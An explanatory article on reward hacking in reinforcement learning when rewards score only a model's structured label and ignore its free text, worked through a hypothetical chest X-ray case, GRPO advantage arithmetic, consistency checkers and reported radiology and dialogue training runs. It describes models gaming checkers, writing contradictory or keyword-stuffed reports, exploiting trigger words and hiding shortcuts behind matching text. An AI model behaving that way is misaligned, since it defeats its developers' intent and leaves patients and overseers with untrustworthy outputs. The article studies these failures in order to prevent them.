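# Checking structured outputs against free text to prevent reward hacking

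## Labels, free text and the reward computed from them

Many language models produce both a label that a program can read and free text for a human reader. The label may be an answer inside a tag, a score in a box or a named field in a JSON record. The text may be a chain of reasoning, a medical report or a critique. Developers often train these models by reinforcement learning, in which a scoring rule gives each output a number (the reward) and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. If the reward depends only on the label, an output can earn full reward even when its text is empty, unreadable or in conflict with the label. One proposed remedy is to check the label and text against each other.

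In a hypothetical example, a model receives a chest X-ray and must return a JSON record with a written report and a field for pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. The model enters "absent" in the field, which matches a radiologist's reference label, but its report describes a small pneumothorax at the top of the right lung. The training program compares only the field with the label, so it gives a reward of 1. A doctor who reads the report may order a second X-ray, while a hospital database that takes in only the field will list the patient as having no pneumothorax.

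The patient and the output are made up, but the set-up is common. *Beyond Where to Look* (2026) describes the standard way to train models that take images. The model gets a picture and a question, writes its reasoning between tags and its answer in a box, and receives a reward that depends only on whether the boxed answer matches the reference.

### From output to reward

Training on the X-ray task would repeat a loop of four steps. The model samples several complete outputs, called rollouts, for the same image. A parser, which is ordinary code, extracts the value of the pneumothorax field from each rollout. The program compares that value with the reference and assigns a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The training algorithm then changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that rollouts with higher rewards become more likely.

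A reward that depends only on whether the label matches the reference is an outcome reward. It is r = 1 if the label equals the reference and r = 0 otherwise, so the formula does not include the report. Some of the literature uses "outcome" more loosely. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses "outcome reward model" for a trained network that gives one score to a whole response, including its reasoning, and "process reward model" for a network that scores each step. Unlike a program that matches labels, an outcome reward model in this sense takes the text as input.

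Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is training in which a program checks the answer. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on methods for training open language models, introduced the name. RLVR keeps the training objective of reinforcement learning from human feedback but replaces the reward model, a second network trained to predict which outputs people prefer, with a verification function. This function returns a fixed amount if the answer is correct (10 in the *Tulu 3* runs) and 0 if it is not. "Verifiable" therefore describes the answer. A program can check whether 42 is correct, but the reward does not depend on the explanation given with it.

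For the update step, many systems use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced as a variant of an older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO usually trains an extra network to estimate how much reward to expect, and the model learns from the difference between that estimate and what it got. GRPO drops the extra network and compares rollouts for the same prompt with one another. The advantage of a rollout, meaning the strength and direction of the push it receives, is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation:

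A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Suppose the model produces 16 rollouts for the X-ray, 12 with "absent" in the field and 4 with "present". The average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each of the 12 matching rollouts gets an advantage of about +0.58, and each of the other 4 gets about −1.73. If all 16 had matched, every advantage would be zero and the reward would not change the model.

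The algorithm then makes the rollouts with positive advantages more likely and the rest less likely. To limit the change, it clips the credit for moving an output's probability far in a single update and applies a penalty that grows as the model drifts from a reference copy of itself. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that every token (a word or piece of a word) in a rollout gets the same advantage. In the X-ray case, the sentence about the small pneumothorax and the word "absent" both get +0.58.

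The best-known example of this recipe is *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), which trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with GRPO on mathematics, programming and logic, drawing 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions at every training step. A template told the model to put its reasoning in one pair of tags and its answer in another. DeepSeek-AI placed no constraint on the content of the reasoning because it suspected that human-defined reasoning patterns would limit what the model could discover. It also avoided learned reward models for the reasoning tasks, because it had seen models exploit them during large-scale training and because retraining them takes a lot of computing power. These are serious reasons for scoring only the label, since comparing an answer with a reference takes little computing power and fluent prose cannot affect the result.

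### Declared and extracted labels

A declared label is a machine-readable value that the model writes, such as the pneumothorax field, a number in a box or a letter between answer tags. An extracted label is a value that a separate program reads from the model's free text.

*Tulu 3* gives a simple example of extraction. For GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems, the model writes out its working, and the training program extracts the final number from the response and compares it with the reference answer. The medical equivalent would be a program that extracts a list of findings from a radiology report.

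If the X-ray task drops the label field and a program derives the label from the report instead, the model can no longer earn the reward by filling in a field that has nothing to do with its report. The program reads the sentence about the right lung and returns "pneumothorax: present", so the rollout earns 0.

Extracting the label from the text leaves other gaps. The extracting program can make mistakes, for instance by recording "the earlier pneumothorax has resolved" as a current finding. Extraction also ties the label to only one passage, and the rest of the text remains unscored. The program extracts only the findings it was built to find, so a report could get the pneumothorax right and invent a broken rib without losing reward. In the arithmetic case, the sums leading up to the final number can be nonsense without affecting the reward.

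### What a format reward checks

Developers often add a format reward, which rewards the model for putting its output in the required format so that a parser can read it. In the DeepSeek-R1-Zero runs, the total reward was the sum of an accuracy reward and a format reward, weighted equally. The format reward encouraged the model to enclose its reasoning in the designated tags.

*RL-STRUCT* (Hu and Wu, 2025) defines a more detailed reward for JSON. One term rewards output that a standard JSON parser accepts, and another rewards output that contains every required key, such as "reasoning" and "answer". A further term rewards conventional formatting, and a small penalty of 0.1 applies if the output is too short or too long. A separate term measures correctness by overlap with a reference answer. Hu and Wu give the parsing and key terms the highest weights because a single missing brace can make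 an output useless to the software that receives it.

None of the formatting terms depends on whether the content is true. A record with "absent" in the pneumothorax field and "n/a" in the report field parses correctly and has both keys. The length penalty might catch that record, but it would not catch a report padded with irrelevant sentences, or the original report, which has a normal length and describes a pneumothorax even though the field is marked "absent".

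The same is true of some rewards computed from the text. When DeepSeek-AI trained the follow-up model, DeepSeek-R1, it added a language consistency reward to stop the model from mixing languages. This reward is the share of words in the reasoning that belong to the target language. With English as the target, the contradictory X-ray report would score 1 because all its words are English.

### Reward hacking and specification gaming

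Reward hacking means earning high reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), an early and influential account, lists it among five practical research problems. The paper describes it as a clever, easy solution that formally maximizes the objective but defeats the designer's purpose. It presents this as a generalization of wireheading, an older term for an agent stimulating its own reward signal directly. Its example is an office-cleaning robot that earns reward when it sees no mess, and so switches off its vision.

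Reward hacking is closely related to "specification gaming", which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". The term became familiar through a public list of examples, which had about 60 entries by then. In one case, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. Krakovna and colleagues also compare the problem to a student who copies the right answers from a classmate and learns nothing, which resembles a correct label above a worthless explanation.

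Some writers, including Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026) in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, use the two terms interchangeably. "Specification" is the broader word, because Krakovna and colleagues use it to cover the training environment as well as the reward. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) divides reward hacking differently, into reward gaming, where the agent exploits a badly specified reward function, and reward tampering, where it interferes with the process that computes the reward. The X-ray model would be an example of reward gaming, because the program computed exactly the reward its designers had written down.

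Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) give the standard formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They compare a true reward, which captures what the designer wants, with a proxy reward, which is used in training. A proxy is hackable if switching from one policy (way of behaving) to another can raise the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward. Otherwise, it is unhackable.

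Their example is a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where the owner values each clean room equally. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable because, although it omits the kitchen, it never reverses the owner's ranking of two cleaning plans. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. Leaving something out of a reward is therefore not always harmful, but it becomes harmful when the omitted part can outweigh the rewarded part.

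A label-only reward on the X-ray task fails this test if the report matters enough. Suppose one model gets the field right in 90% of cases but writes reports that contradict it, while another gets the field right in 88% of cases and writes accurate reports. The first model scores higher on the label-only reward, but a hospital that relies on the reports would want the second.

The definition is strict because it requires only that such a pair of policies exist, and training might never find the bad one. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead defines hacking relative to a base policy, a reference way of behaving such as typical human driving. The proxy must first correlate with the true reward under the base policy, and hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy produces a policy with less true reward than the base policy had. The choice of definition affects how to judge a training run. Suppose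 a model's labels improved during training while its reports stayed as poor as before. The reward neglected the reports, but the model as a whole got no worse, so under the *Correlated Proxies* definition it did not hack the reward. It would have hacked the reward if the reports had deteriorated enough to outweigh the better labels. Telling these cases apart requires measuring the quality of the reports before training begins.

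### Agreement, truth and faithfulness

Complaints that a model's text and label "don't match" can refer to quite different faults, and a check for one may miss the others.

Agreement, or label-text consistency, means that a reader who saw only the free text would choose the same label. The X-ray output fails because the report points to "present" but the field contains "absent". A report that never mentioned the pleural space (the gap where the air would collect) would also fail, because a reader could not infer any label from it. A check for contradictions alone would miss this omission and would pass even an empty report.

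Truth is a matter of how the label and the text relate to the patient. If the lung is in fact normal and the reference is right, the four possible combinations come out like this:

| Field | Report | Do they agree? | Which is true? | Outcome reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| absent | describes a pneumothorax | no | the field | 1 |
| absent | finds no pneumothorax | yes | both | 1 |
| present | describes a pneumothorax | yes | neither | 0 |
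| present | finds no pneumothorax | no | the report | 0 |

The outcome reward depends only on the field, not the report. A reward based only on agreement between the two would be given in both middle rows, even though the field and the report are both wrong in one of them.

The reference can also be mistaken. Small pneumothoraces are easy to miss, and the radiologist may have missed this one. In that case, the original output's field is false and its report is true, but the reward is still 1. A developer who resolved the disagreement by changing the report to match the field would remove the only correct statement in the record. Disagreement between the field and the report is evidence that one of them is wrong, but it doesn't show which one.

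A report is faithful when its text reflects how the model actually reached its label. Suppose the pneumothorax field is "absent" and the report explains that the lung markings extend to the chest wall on both sides. The label and the text agree, and both are true. But the report is unfaithful if the model actually chose "absent" because the image contains no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to let trapped air out, and most of the positive images in its training data showed one. This could harm the next patient with an untreated pneumothorax, because that X-ray also has no drain and the model may well return "absent" with the same sentence about lung markings.

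A text can also be faithful to what the model concluded and still be false. For example, a fold of skin can look like the edge of a collapsed lung. If the model mistakes the fold for that edge, reports the edge and fills in "present", the report is wrong even though it matches what the model concluded.

Faithfulness is the hardest of the three to check, because the finished output does not contain the evidence. A reader can judge agreement from the record alone, and truth from the record and the patient. To find out whether the chest drain influenced the field, someone would have to edit the drain into or out of the image and see whether the field changed. An outcome reward does not help. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that a checker that discards the intermediate steps cannot tell a careful deduction from a guess with reasoning made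 up to fit it.

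## Why a reward on the label leaves the text free

In the X-ray task, let x be the image, t the report, l the value in the pneumothorax field and l* the radiologist's reference. The model gives every pair of report and field value a probability, π(t, l | x). Its expected reward on the image is the sum, over all pairs, of that probability times the reward R(l, l*). Since R does not depend on t, one can add up the reports first:

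Σ π(t, l | x) · R(l, l*) over all t and l = Σ π(l | x) · R(l, l*) over all l

Here π(l | x) is the marginal distribution of the label, or how often each value appears in the field regardless of the report. If the reward is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, the right-hand side is just π(l* | x), the probability that the field is correct. Two models that fill in the field correctly 90% of the time both get an expected reward of 0.9, even if one writes accurate reports and the other writes text unrelated to the input. So if a model is optimal under this reward, every model with the same label distribution is also optimal, whatever text it writes.

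Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026) state this result in *Judging the Justification* for generative judges, models that compare two answers, write a rationale and pick a winner. The judges' training data has a reference verdict for each comparison but no reference rationale. A reward on the verdict therefore constrains only the marginal distribution of verdicts, so two judges can earn the same reward with very different rationales.

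A reward on the label can still affect the text, because the text usually comes before the label and can help the model find it. In *BOW*, Shen, Xu and colleagues (2025) examine this for models that reason about the next word in a passage. They split the training update into two parts. The first changes how the model picks an answer given what it has written, and the second changes the writing itself, according to how much reward tends to follow each text. The second part favours texts that lead to the right answer more often than others. But if the model would pick the same answer whatever it had written, the second part averages to zero, while the first can still improve accuracy.

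A label-only reward shapes the text as long as the label depends on it. But it selects for text that helps the model produce the correct label, which need not help a doctor. Private shorthand would work as well as plain English. So would a report that describes a pneumothorax, provided the model reliably follows such reports with the label "absent" when that label is correct.

The text can also change during training even when every wording earns the same reward. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) models GRPO as natural selection among recurring ways of answering. In its simplified model, which leaves out clipping and the penalty for drifting from the reference copy, whichever of several equally good ways of answering was most common at the start takes over, because training samples it more often and so reinforces it more often. If this carries over to reports, a model that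 began with a slight habit of writing "no acute abnormality" above correct fields could end up writing little else, although the reward never favoured the phrase.

### When a program takes the label from the text

The same argument applies when an extractor E reads the label from the report t. The reward is 1 if E(t) matches the correct label l*, and 0 otherwise. Every report that E maps to l* gets a reward of 1, so the model can write any of them and still be optimal. If E is a crude keyword search and the correct label is pneumothorax, a report containing only the word "pneumothorax" gets a reward of 1.

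The set of accepted outputs can be surprisingly large. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty reward checkers, describes a mathematics checker that accepts answers off by one whenever the reference is 10,000 or more. It also describes language-model graders that approve a response consisting only of a colon. In one training run against a grader with this sort of weakness, 94% of the outputs became the words "Thought Process:". These graders accepted texts that contained no answer, so the reward no longer controlled even the label.

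Length rules, such as the minimum of 100 characters of reasoning in *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026), constrain the text only a little, because filler can still meet them.

### Groups in which every label is right

A GRPO group with identical rewards produces no update from the reward. *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the chance that a group has both right and wrong labels as 1 − (1 − p)^N − p^N, where N is the number of rollouts and p is the probability that each is right. With 16 rollouts, the share of groups in which every label is right rises from 19% at an accuracy of 90% to 44% at 95% and 85% at 99%, so the reward changes the model less often as the labels improve. In these groups, an accurate report and a contradictory one both get an advantage of zero. The drift penalty still applies, but it pulls the text towards the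 reference copy's habits, whatever those are.

Mixed groups don't separate good reports from bad ones either, because every rollout with a right label gets the same positive advantage. This advantage is the square root of the ratio of wrong to right rollouts. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) points out that lucky guesses can therefore get large advantages. If one rollout in 16 is right, its advantage is about 3.9, whereas 15 right rollouts would get about 0.26 each. Training thus very strongly reinforces the text accompanying a lucky guess on a hard image.

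*Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) proposes fixing the missing updates by replacing the group average with a fixed threshold, so that a right answer always gets +1 and a wrong one −1. Groups with only right labels then produce an update, but it makes all 16 reports more likely, including those whose text contradicts the label.

A training signal about the text has to be based on the text itself. When all the judgments sampled for a comparison reach the right verdict, Sun and colleagues score their rationales and use the best and worst as a training pair, if their scores are far enough apart. Both judgments give the same verdict, so which one the training favours depends only on the quality of the rationale.

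### Adding or multiplying a consistency check

Let C(t, l) be 1 if a checker finds that the report and the field agree, and 0 if it doesn't. A developer could add this to the label reward, for example as R + 0.5C, or multiply the two. *ReCode* (2025), which trains models to write programs, uses an intermediate form, in which a score for the reasoning counts only if the program works. With the same weight as the sum, that would be R + 0.5 × R × C. For a perfect checker, the rewards are:

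| Label | Text | Sum | Product | Bonus only if label is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | agrees | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| right | disagrees | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| wrong | agrees | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| wrong | disagrees | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If every label in a group is right, all three rules give the same advantages, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation and so removes the scale of the reward. For example, if 12 of 16 reports agree with their fields, those 12 get an advantage of about +0.58 and the other 4 get about −1.73. *GDEPO* (2026) shows that a summed reward can give a correct rollout a negative advantage, and treats this as a defect. But the developer wants that negative advantage when the rollout's report contradicts its correct label.

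The sum and the product train the model differently when some labels are wrong. Suppose that all 16 rollouts for a hard image have the wrong field, but 4 have reports that agree with their fields. The sum gives these 4 rollouts a reward of 0.5 and the rest 0, so the 4 get an advantage of +1.73, and the model learns to write reports that support the wrong diagnosis. The product gives all 16 a reward of 0, so the model learns nothing from them. *CoRPO* (2025) shows that a failed rollout is reinforced whenever its reward exceeds the group's average, which is common early in training and on difficult tasks. *H²R* (2026) reports that 34.2% of incorrect responses in a mathematics experiment received high reasoning scores when no gate was in place.

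The product works as a logical AND, which is how *SAIL-RL* (2025) describes its own product of three scores. Sun and colleagues use the geometric mean of three scores (the cube root of their product) for a similar reason. Scores of 1, 1 and 0 have an ordinary average of two thirds but a geometric mean of 0, so two high scores can't make up for a zero.

The drawback of this strictness is that the product gives a right field with a contradictory report the same 0 as a wrong field, so the reward doesn't reflect that the field was right. Suppose the model gets a hard image right 10% of the time, and half of those outputs have agreeing reports. Then only 5% of rollouts receive a reward, and 44% of groups of 16 contain no reward, compared with 19% if the label alone counted. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, warns that a model cannot learn a behaviour if the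 gate on its reward hardly ever opens. It suggests first training the model on worked examples, giving partial credit or starting with easier tasks.

### How accurate the checker has to be

Checkers make mistakes. Let a be the share of inconsistent outputs the checker wrongly accepts, and b the share of consistent outputs it wrongly rejects. Suppose there are two ways to do the X-ray task. The shortcut fills in the field from a cue such as a missing chest drain, and gets it right with probability p_s. Careful reading examines the lung, and gets the field right with probability p_h. Assume for now that the shortcut's report always disagrees with its field, that the careful report always agrees with its field, and that the checker's errors don't depend on whether the field is right.

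Under the product, the shortcut earns a × p_s on average and careful reading earns (1 − b) × p_h. The shortcut pays better when

a > (1 − b) × p_h / p_s

With p_s = 0.9, p_h = 0.5 and b = 0.05, the threshold is 0.95 × 0.5 / 0.9, or about 0.53. The checker could therefore miss half of all contradictions and careful reading would still earn more than the shortcut. A label-only reward is equivalent to a checker that accepts everything (a = 1, b = 0), so the shortcut earns more whenever it is more accurate than careful reading.

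The threshold drops quickly as careful reading gets harder. If careful reading succeeds only 10% of the time and the other numbers stay the same, the shortcut earns more reward once the checker accepts more than about 11% of contradictory outputs. A checker that is adequate on easy images may therefore fail on difficult ones, even if its error rates are the same on both.

Adding the two rewards requires choosing their weights carefully. With the original numbers, the shortcut earns 0.9 + 0.5a and careful reading earns 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.975, so the shortcut earns more once a exceeds 0.15. Raising the weight on C from 0.5 to 1 moves the threshold to 0.55, but then a wrong field with an agreeing report earns as much as a right field with a contradictory one. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) multiplies its two rewards partly to avoid having to balance them, although multiplying instead of adding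 made a large difference in only one of the two tasks it compared.

The selection model of Rad and colleagues explains why comparing averages is informative. In this model, a way of answering spreads if its expected reward is above the group's average. When there are only good and bad answers, the direction of training depends on the share of good answers the checker accepts minus the share of bad ones it accepts. If this difference is positive, training eliminates the bad answers, and checker noise only slows the process. In the X-ray case, the corresponding difference is (1 − b) × p_h − a × p_s. It is 0.475 when a is 0 and 0.115 when a is 0.4, so training should still favor careful reading in the second case, but more slowly. Rad and colleagues trained a small model on programming tasks with artificial noise in the reward and found the predicted reversal in the direction of training.

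The weakest assumption in this calculation is that shortcut reports always contradict their fields. As the chest-drain example showed, a model can take a shortcut and still write a matching report. If a share c of shortcut reports match their fields, the shortcut's expected reward under a perfect checker is c × p_s. This exceeds p_h when c is above 5/9, or about 56%, and then no improvement in the checker can help. Language models write matching text easily, and the product rewards a shortcut more when the report matches. It could therefore train the model to hide its shortcuts instead of giving them up.

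The calculation also treats a as a fixed number. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) distinguish random checker errors from systematic ones, which depend on something in the output and can be triggered by a model that learns how. They trained models on sums with decimals, using checkers altered to accept any output that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to open its answers with it, and its accuracy levelled off below that of normal training. When the word was "python", the model learned to write code followed by made-up results, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. Such a collapse could happen even when the checker's false acceptance rate was very low at first.

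A developer who measures a before training may therefore get a reassuring figure that doesn't last. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker without reference answers whose false acceptance rate rose from 32% to 83% as the model writing the answers got stronger. That was a different task and not a training run, but a rise of that size would cross the 0.53 line. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), however, studied program tests that naturally let some wrong programs through, and found that training did not make those programs more common. A moderate error rate seems tolerable if the model can't find and repeat whatever triggers the errors.

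### Blind and sighted checkers

A checker can be sighted or blind. A sighted checker receives both the report and the field and decides whether they agree. A blind checker receives only the report and produces its own label, which ordinary code then compares with the field.

A checker that sees the label may be swayed by it. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) shows a related weakness in language-model judges that can inspect the work they are judging. In its main example, a judge confirmed that a database transfer had moved all 200 rows, but failed the job anyway because a false note said an expert had rejected it. The note came from outside the output, so the result applies here only by analogy. A checker that has to infer the label from the text without seeing it also handles empty reports, since it can only guess the label from them, whereas a search for contradictions would pass them.

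Hiding the label from the checker may not be enough if the checker is still given the question. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026), a second model predicts the answer from the question and the reasoning. If that model can solve the question unaided, it may give the right answer even when the reasoning is worthless.

Shen and colleagues prove an extreme version of this. The model writes its text from the context alone, so the text adds no information about the right answer beyond what is in the context. An ideal scorer that sees the context would therefore give the right answer the same probability whatever the text said, and the reward would not favor one text over another. Real scorers are not ideal, and good reasoning may well help a weak one. Shen and colleagues still give their scorer only the text, and the reward is the probability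 it assigns to the correct next word. The equivalent for X-rays is a checker that sees neither the field nor the image, so the report must contain everything the checker needs.

A blind checker constrains the text less than it seems to, because it only extracts a label from the report. If E(t) is that label, the product reward is positive only when the declared field and E(t) both match the reference. This rules out the original X-ray output, but the text is otherwise as free as before, as long as the checker extracts the right label. "No pneumothorax" followed by nonsense would pass. Shen and colleagues saw a mild form of this problem, as some of their trained texts merely listed a few candidate words or stated the favoured one in slightly longer prose. They added a penalty for texts that moved the scorer's predictions too far from those it made with the context alone.

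### When the label and the text are wrong together

A consistency check C(t, l) depends only on the report t and the field l, so it gives the same result whether or not the patient's lung has collapsed. A model trained on C alone could earn full reward by writing "no pneumothorax" and "absent" for every image. Hiding the label from the checker or making the checker perfectly accurate wouldn't change that.

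In the product, only the label reward R ties the output to the patient, and R is only as accurate as the reference. If the radiologist missed a small pneumothorax, the model is rewarded only when the field and the report both make the same mistake. Once the model is in use, new X-rays arrive without references. A hospital that ran only the consistency check on them would catch records in which the field and report disagree, but would pass those in which both make the same mistake.

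Using the model's own majority answer in place of a reference doesn't solve this. Gupta and Joshi conclude from the studies they surveyed that such training can be kept stable for longer without any outside signal, but that the added stability cannot correct a majority that is systematically wrong.

R and C can also both miss false statements that don't affect the label. Sun and colleagues give an example in which two answers state how long light takes to travel 7.15 × 10^12 metres. One correctly gives about 6.62 hours, and the other gives about 5 minutes. Two rationales both pick the first answer, but one also calls the 5-minute figure factually correct and prefers the first answer mainly for its presentation. Both rationales score 1.0 for how well their conclusions support the verdict. A separate score for the validity of their claims is 0.944 for the sound rationale and 0.232 for the other.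 The problem goes beyond this example, because the support score detected only 19.5% of the cases in which Sun and colleagues planted invented evidence in rationales.

A checker needs the question or the image to catch such errors, but a scorer with that access can arrive at the label without using the text. The two jobs therefore need separate checks. One gets only the text and tests whether it agrees with the label, and the other has the source material and tests each claim. The second is harder to build. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) argues that judging a chain of reasoning usually takes more ability than judging a final answer, and that a model that can't tell whether an answer is right may be no more reliable about the reasoning behind it.

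## Training runs in which label scores rose and the text got worse

When a reward doesn't depend on the text, the text can get worse but won't necessarily do so. Researchers in dialogue systems, radiology, content moderation and chart reading have described what happened in actual training runs. Their accounts are a poor guide to how often the text gets worse, because people write up the failures they notice and nobody has counted the runs in which the text stayed sound. Researchers also can't attribute the decline to the reward without training the same starting model on a different reward and comparing the results, which not all of them did.

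### Dialogue systems

The oldest case involves systems that find restaurants and book hotels. MultiWOZ, a collection of about 10,000 written conversations released in 2018, gives each conversation a user goal, such as finding a cheap restaurant in the centre of Cambridge and getting its phone number. Researchers replace specific values in the replies with placeholder tokens to make the replies easier to compare, so every phone number becomes the same token.

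The scoring program goes through the conversation reply by reply. When a reply contains the placeholder for a restaurant's name, the program searches a database for restaurants that fit the user's requests so far and records an offer. At the end, it checks whether the offer fits the goal, which gives the inform rate. It then checks whether a placeholder for each requested detail, such as the phone number, appeared in any reply. The conversation counts as a success if it passes both checks.

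Success is therefore an extracted label, and the words around the placeholders don't affect it. A long reply that lists the name, address, phone number and postcode in no sensible order can succeed just as a polite sentence can. If success is also the reward, a model that chooses its replies word by word can learn to write such lists.

Zhao, Xie and Eskenazi (2019), in *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents with Latent Variable Models*, responded by limiting reinforcement learning to one part of a two-part model. An encoder reads the conversation and picks a latent action, a compact code for what to say next, and a decoder turns the code into words. Both parts are first trained on human conversations, and reinforcement learning then updates only the encoder. The decoder keeps the phrasing it learned from people, so the model can learn to offer a phone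 number sooner but has much less room to learn gibberish.

The reward in this method still doesn't depend on coherence. The method only makes it harder for training to produce incoherent replies, much as GRPO's drift penalty does.

### How programs score a radiology report

Radiology has the same problem with higher stakes. A report-writing model usually produces no separate label, so developers use programs to extract the findings from its report and a radiologist's, then compare the two.

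CheXbert is a neural network that reads a chest X-ray report and assigns a state to each of 14 categories, including pneumothorax, pneumonia, fracture and support devices. The four possible states are positive, negative, uncertain and not mentioned, as in an older program, the CheXpert labeler. For example, "Small pneumothorax at the top of the right lung" would make pneumothorax positive. Running CheXbert on the radiologist's report gives a second set of states, and a score called F1 measures how well the two sets match.

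How a developer groups the four states affects which omissions lower the score. In *REVA-PO*, Guo, Tahir and Wang (2026) count positive as 1 and the other three states as 0 when they use the CheXpert labeler. Under that rule, a report that says "no pneumothorax" and one that never mentions the pleural space get the same score, although a doctor would learn less from the second.

RadGraph extracts more detail. It marks the clinical entities in a report, such as anatomical structures and observations, and the relations between them. In the pneumothorax sentence, it would link "pneumothorax" to "lung" as its location and "small" to "pneumothorax" as a modifier. RadGraph F1 measures the overlap between this graph and the one from the reference report. If we count only entities, the formula is

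F1 = 2 × matches / (entities in the model's report + entities in the reference)

This formula can reward leaving out correct entities. Suppose the reference has 10 entities and the model's report has 12, of which 5 match. The score is 10/22, or about 0.45. If the model cuts the report to its 5 safest entities and 4 of them match, the score rises to 8/15, or about 0.53, even though the report has one fewer correct entity.

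### Very short reports and strings of keywords

Gundersen, Deperrois and colleagues (2025) provide the clearest comparison of rewards in *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning*. They started from RadVLM, an 8-billion-parameter model they had already trained on more than a million pairs of chest X-rays and text. They trained it with GRPO under four rewards and measured the resulting reports on the same test set. BERTScore compares a report's wording with the reference report by similarity of meaning, and GLEU compares it by shared word sequences. GREEN, which they never used as a reward, is a language-model judge that looks for clinically significant errors and matched findings. RadCliQ is a composite score.

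| Reward used in training | RadGraph F1 | CheXbert F1 | GREEN | RadCliQ (lower is better) | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (starting model) | 19.0 | 49.0 | 29.1 | 1.14 | 207 |
| RadGraph F1 | 20.1 | 34.1 | 23.5 | 1.20 | 93 |
| BERTScore | 23.9 | 56.5 | 33.1 | 0.93 | 206 |
| GLEU | 25.3 | 56.0 | 33.7 | 0.92 | 209 |
| RadCliQ | 25.8 | 57.0 | 32.7 | 0.86 | 171 |

The RadGraph reward improved RadGraph F1 by about one point and worsened every other measure. The average report shrank to 93 characters, about as long as "The lungs are clear. There is no pleural effusion or pneumothorax. The heart size is normal." CheXbert F1 fell by 15 points, so the reports had lost or changed findings as well as losing padding. Gundersen and colleagues call this a strong sign of reward hacking. The choice of reward is the likely cause, because the other three runs started from the same model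 and their reports didn't collapse. However, the comparison gives only one figure per reward, without error bars.

In the table, the model trained on the RadGraph reward has a lower RadGraph F1 than the models trained on the other three rewards, although a model that had fully exploited that reward should have scored highest. This may be partly because training used a "complete" version of the score and the evaluation used a "partial" one, and the two treat relations differently. The model may also have settled early on short reports because they raised the score quickly, and then stopped producing the longer ones that would have scored better. The reward would then have made the reports worse for only a small gain in score.

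Guo and colleagues found that RadGraph F1 can also score repeated keywords above a readable report. In their example, the reference report describes clear lungs, a normal heart and intact bones, with no effusion or pneumonia. A readable candidate report with nearly the same content scores 0.500, while one that begins "lungs lungs clear clear" and continues with repeated keywords scores 0.750. BLEU-4, a score based on shared sequences of up to four words, reverses the order, giving the readable report 0.167 and the keywords 0.029.

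That example shows that the score can favour nonsense, but not that training leads to it. When Guo and colleagues used RadGraph F1 as the reward, their model stayed slightly above its starting point on the other measures. Its CheXpert F1, for instance, rose from 0.474 to 0.480, while a model they trained on BLEU-4 reached 0.506. RadGraph F1 was a less useful reward than BLEU-4, but the model didn't collapse as it did in RadVLM.

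One possible reason is that Guo and colleagues held their model closer to its starting point. Their drift penalty had a base weight of 0.10, compared with 0.01 for Gundersen and colleagues. Their method also returns the model every three epochs (passes through the training data) to whichever saved version did best on a mix of validation scores, most of which measure wording. A model that drifted into keyword lists would do badly on that mix and lose its recent changes. The two studies also differ in their models and data, so this comparison can't show whether that is the reason. But when Guo and colleagues removed the drift penalty from their main BLEU-4 run, the rewards fell towards zero early in training.

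### Composite rewards for reports

Gundersen and colleagues chose RadCliQ as the reward. It puts RadGraph F1, CheXbert similarity, BERTScore and BLEU on a common scale and adds them with fixed weights. A keyword string might do well on RadGraph F1 but would lose points on BERTScore and BLEU, which compare wording, and a report that omitted findings would lose points on CheXbert similarity. The usual weakness of a sum is that a high score can offset a low one, but this caused no visible trouble in this run, and all seven measures improved.

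Reports in the RadCliQ run still became 17% shorter. Gundersen and colleagues attribute the shortening they saw in a related model to the reward discouraging unwanted statements. The run's GREEN score rose from 29.1 to 32.7, which is some evidence that the cuts were harmless, since GREEN wasn't part of the reward. Gundersen and colleagues warn that GREEN tends to favour longer reports. This may explain why the GLEU and BERTScore runs scored slightly higher on it than the RadCliQ run, but it can't explain why they beat the starting model, whose reports were just as long as theirs.

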